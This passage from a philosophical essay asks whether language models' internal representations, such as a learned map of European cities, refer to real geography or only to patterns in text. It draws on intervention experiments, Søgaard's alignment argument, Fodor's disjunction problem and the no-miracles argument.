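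A more serious alternative is that the network's map represents the text rather than the geography of Europe. Cities that are close together tend to appear in the same passages, so a map of which names occur together would look somewhat like a map of Europe. The network might use only its map's correspondence with the text, in which case the match with geography would be a side effect.

Williams proposes intervening on a network's states to test whether they represent geography or patterns in the text. We could adjust the states to fit geography better and the text worse, or the other way round, and see which change improves the network's performance more. This requires cases where geography and the patterns in the text differ. For instance, London and New York probably appear together far more often than we would expect from their distance.

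Williams describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues used probes to find the directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the models' internal states along those directions. Moving a city's state away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving it towards them helped only slightly. This suggests that the models use something along these directions, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether a text-based map would explain the result equally well.

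Other, less direct evidence suggests that networks respond to relations between states. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" when a model added it in certain layers. Adding the same vector to the state for China often produced "Beijing". But the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

Whether a model's answer succeeds depends on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard yet. "Warsaw" is then still a success for a model whose task is to predict text, because most people would write it, but a failure for a model whose task is to give correct answers. Williams uses a model's training to decide which task it has. Neither of the models that Chen and colleagues tested had been trained on human feedback, so he thinks the models should have been scored on how probable their answers were. A text predictor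 may still exploit a correspondence with real geography to predict what people write, but its task does not guarantee this.

### Does alignment show that representations refer?

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models' internal states refer to things in the world because separately trained networks can be aligned. Computers can match words in two languages without a dictionary by comparing only how the words' vectors are arranged. Vectors from language models also map fairly accurately onto vectors from vision models. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if language models had learned only how words relate to other words.

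He distinguishes *weak* reference, to some other representation of the world such as a set of images, from *strong* reference, to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind. His answer to Newman is that the distances between a network's vectors are fixed before anyone looks for a match, so we can't invent a relation afterwards to make the match succeed.

That is a good reason to think alignment is a real discovery, but not that it shows reference. Suppose one network learns from English fantasy novels and another from Polish ones, all set in the same imaginary country. Their maps of its cities might align very well, although none of the cities exist. The networks would only have learned the same relations between names. Weak reference is also a relation between representations, so it doesn't solve the vector grounding problem.

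Søgaard has a separate objection to accounts like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, which give training on feedback a special role. Suppose a model is already so good that this training changes none of its weights. The models before and after training are then identical, but only the second has the history these accounts require for reference. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people copy both, these accounts imply that some of the copies refer and others don't, although nothing inside them differs.

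Philosophers who appeal to history to explain content have faced similar cases. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of a person. Shea accepts that the duplicate's states would have no settled content at first, and would acquire it as the duplicate learned from its surroundings. Someone who takes this view can say the same about the copied networks, but then content no longer helps to predict what a network will do, since both copies always behave alike.

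Søgaard thinks both internal structure and external history contribute to meaning. Relations between a network's states could fix what its colour words mean, while names would depend more on how people have used them. This seems plausible for city names. A map can show that a city lies between Berlin and Minsk, but the name "Warsaw" refers to that city because of how people have used it.

### Which of several correlated things?

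The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a difficulty for any theory that says a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a dog usually causes a certain brain state, but a horse in bad light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse caused an error. But the state might equally well represent "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case there was no error. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. The pattern of light that reaches the eye also helps cause the state, so the theory must explain why the state represents the dog and not the light.

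*The Concept of Representation in ML* examines claims that neural networks converge on reality. A network's internal state for Warsaw varies with the city's location, but also with the word "Warsaw", the words around it and what people believe about the city. Another network may have a similar state because of any of these. Similarity measures compare how the two networks arrange their inputs, so they can't show which of these either state represents.

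The paper recommends asking what a state does in the system, especially how later parts of the system use it. This helps in many cases. For example, frogs evolved to snap at small dark things that fly past because those things were usually food. So when a frog swallows a pellet, its behaviour has failed, even though the pellet was small, dark and moving.

For networks, we can combine this idea with the three criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. We could test the last criterion for the map by replacing the state for Warsaw with the state for Lagos and checking whether the network then outputs that Warsaw is in Africa.

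A network that passed all three tests would have a state that works as a location in its calculations, but we still might not know whether that state represents the real location or the location that most texts imply. If the two never differed in training, the history of selection may not distinguish them either, just as training a network on digits whose colour always matched their shape would not favour using one over the other. In that case, we can say only that the state represents one or the other.

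### Would a network's success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the *no-miracles argument* from scientific theories to neural networks. In their version, a network could hardly succeed on new data unless its internal variables captured some real structure. Søgaard adds that language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to find patterns that let them predict the rest. A model that correctly answers thousands of unfamiliar questions about distances between cities probably has some kind of internal map of those cities.

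The argument is weaker when the new data resemble the old. The taxi network that nearly always found the shortest route had a badly wrong street map, and the network that predicted planets' orbits did not apply Newton's law of gravity. Neither task required the structure that researchers were looking for, so success without it was not a miracle.

The argument also leaves out how often networks without an accurate map pass the test. Suppose that training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 networks, 10 of which have an accurate map. All 10 pass our test, as do 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 networks. A network that passes then has only about a 17% chance (10 in 60) of having an accurate map. We rarely know the true proportions, but fewer networks without an accurate map would pass a harder test.

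Another objection comes from Bas van Fraassen, who answered the original argument by saying that science succeeds because scientists discard theories that fail. Training similarly discards settings of the weights that predict badly. This selection explains why the remaining networks did well in training, but not why they also do well on unfamiliar questions, which a realist can still ask.

Even where the argument works, it shows only that the network has captured some structure. This could be the structure of the texts, which is real too. To conclude that a state represents the cities, we would also have to show that the network's success depends on how well the state matches them.

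Some machine learning researchers treat the structures that networks learn as useful constructions. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five machine learning papers and found that three took this view and none took the realist view that networks discover structures that exist in nature. Because only one person classified the papers and the sample was so small, the result is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

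### Objective or relative content?

The theories differ in what a network's content depends on, and therefore in what evidence could support a claim about it.

| What determines the content | What the content is relative to | Evidence needed for the map of cities |
|---|---|---|
| History of a word's use | A community of speakers | That the model takes part in the community's use of "Warsaw", and what excludes other referents |
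| Speaker's intentions | The speaker | Internal states that select one meaning of a name and control what the model writes |
| Information and selection | The training task | That training preserved the map because it showed where cities are |
| Exploited correspondence | The task | That performance depends more on the match with geography than on the match with the text |
| Reader's interpretation | The reader | Only how people interpret the output |

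On the last theory, content is entirely up to the interpreter. On the two theories about tasks, content depends on what a network does or what training selected it to do, and describing the network differently doesn't change it. Suppose two networks have identical maps, but one has learned to name the country a city is in and the other to estimate flight times. The first would do just as well if we rearranged the countries on its map, as long as each city stayed with its own country and the later layers changed to match, but the second needs the distances between cities. So the same position on the map could represent only a city's country in the first network but its location in the second, and each would be a fact about that network.

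This kind of objectivity has limits. We have to decide how to describe the task, and training does not always determine the description, as the raters' mistaken beliefs showed. The philosopher Frances Egan has also argued that Shea's account relies on judgements about which explanation of a system's success is simplest. If so, content depends partly on what the people explaining the system find simple.

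A network's content also need not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that networks learn under very different pressures from ours, so they may track features of the world that we have no words for. For example, what we call a map of cities might track how easily people get from one place to another. We would find this out only if ease of travel predicted the effects of our interventions better than latitude and longitude did.
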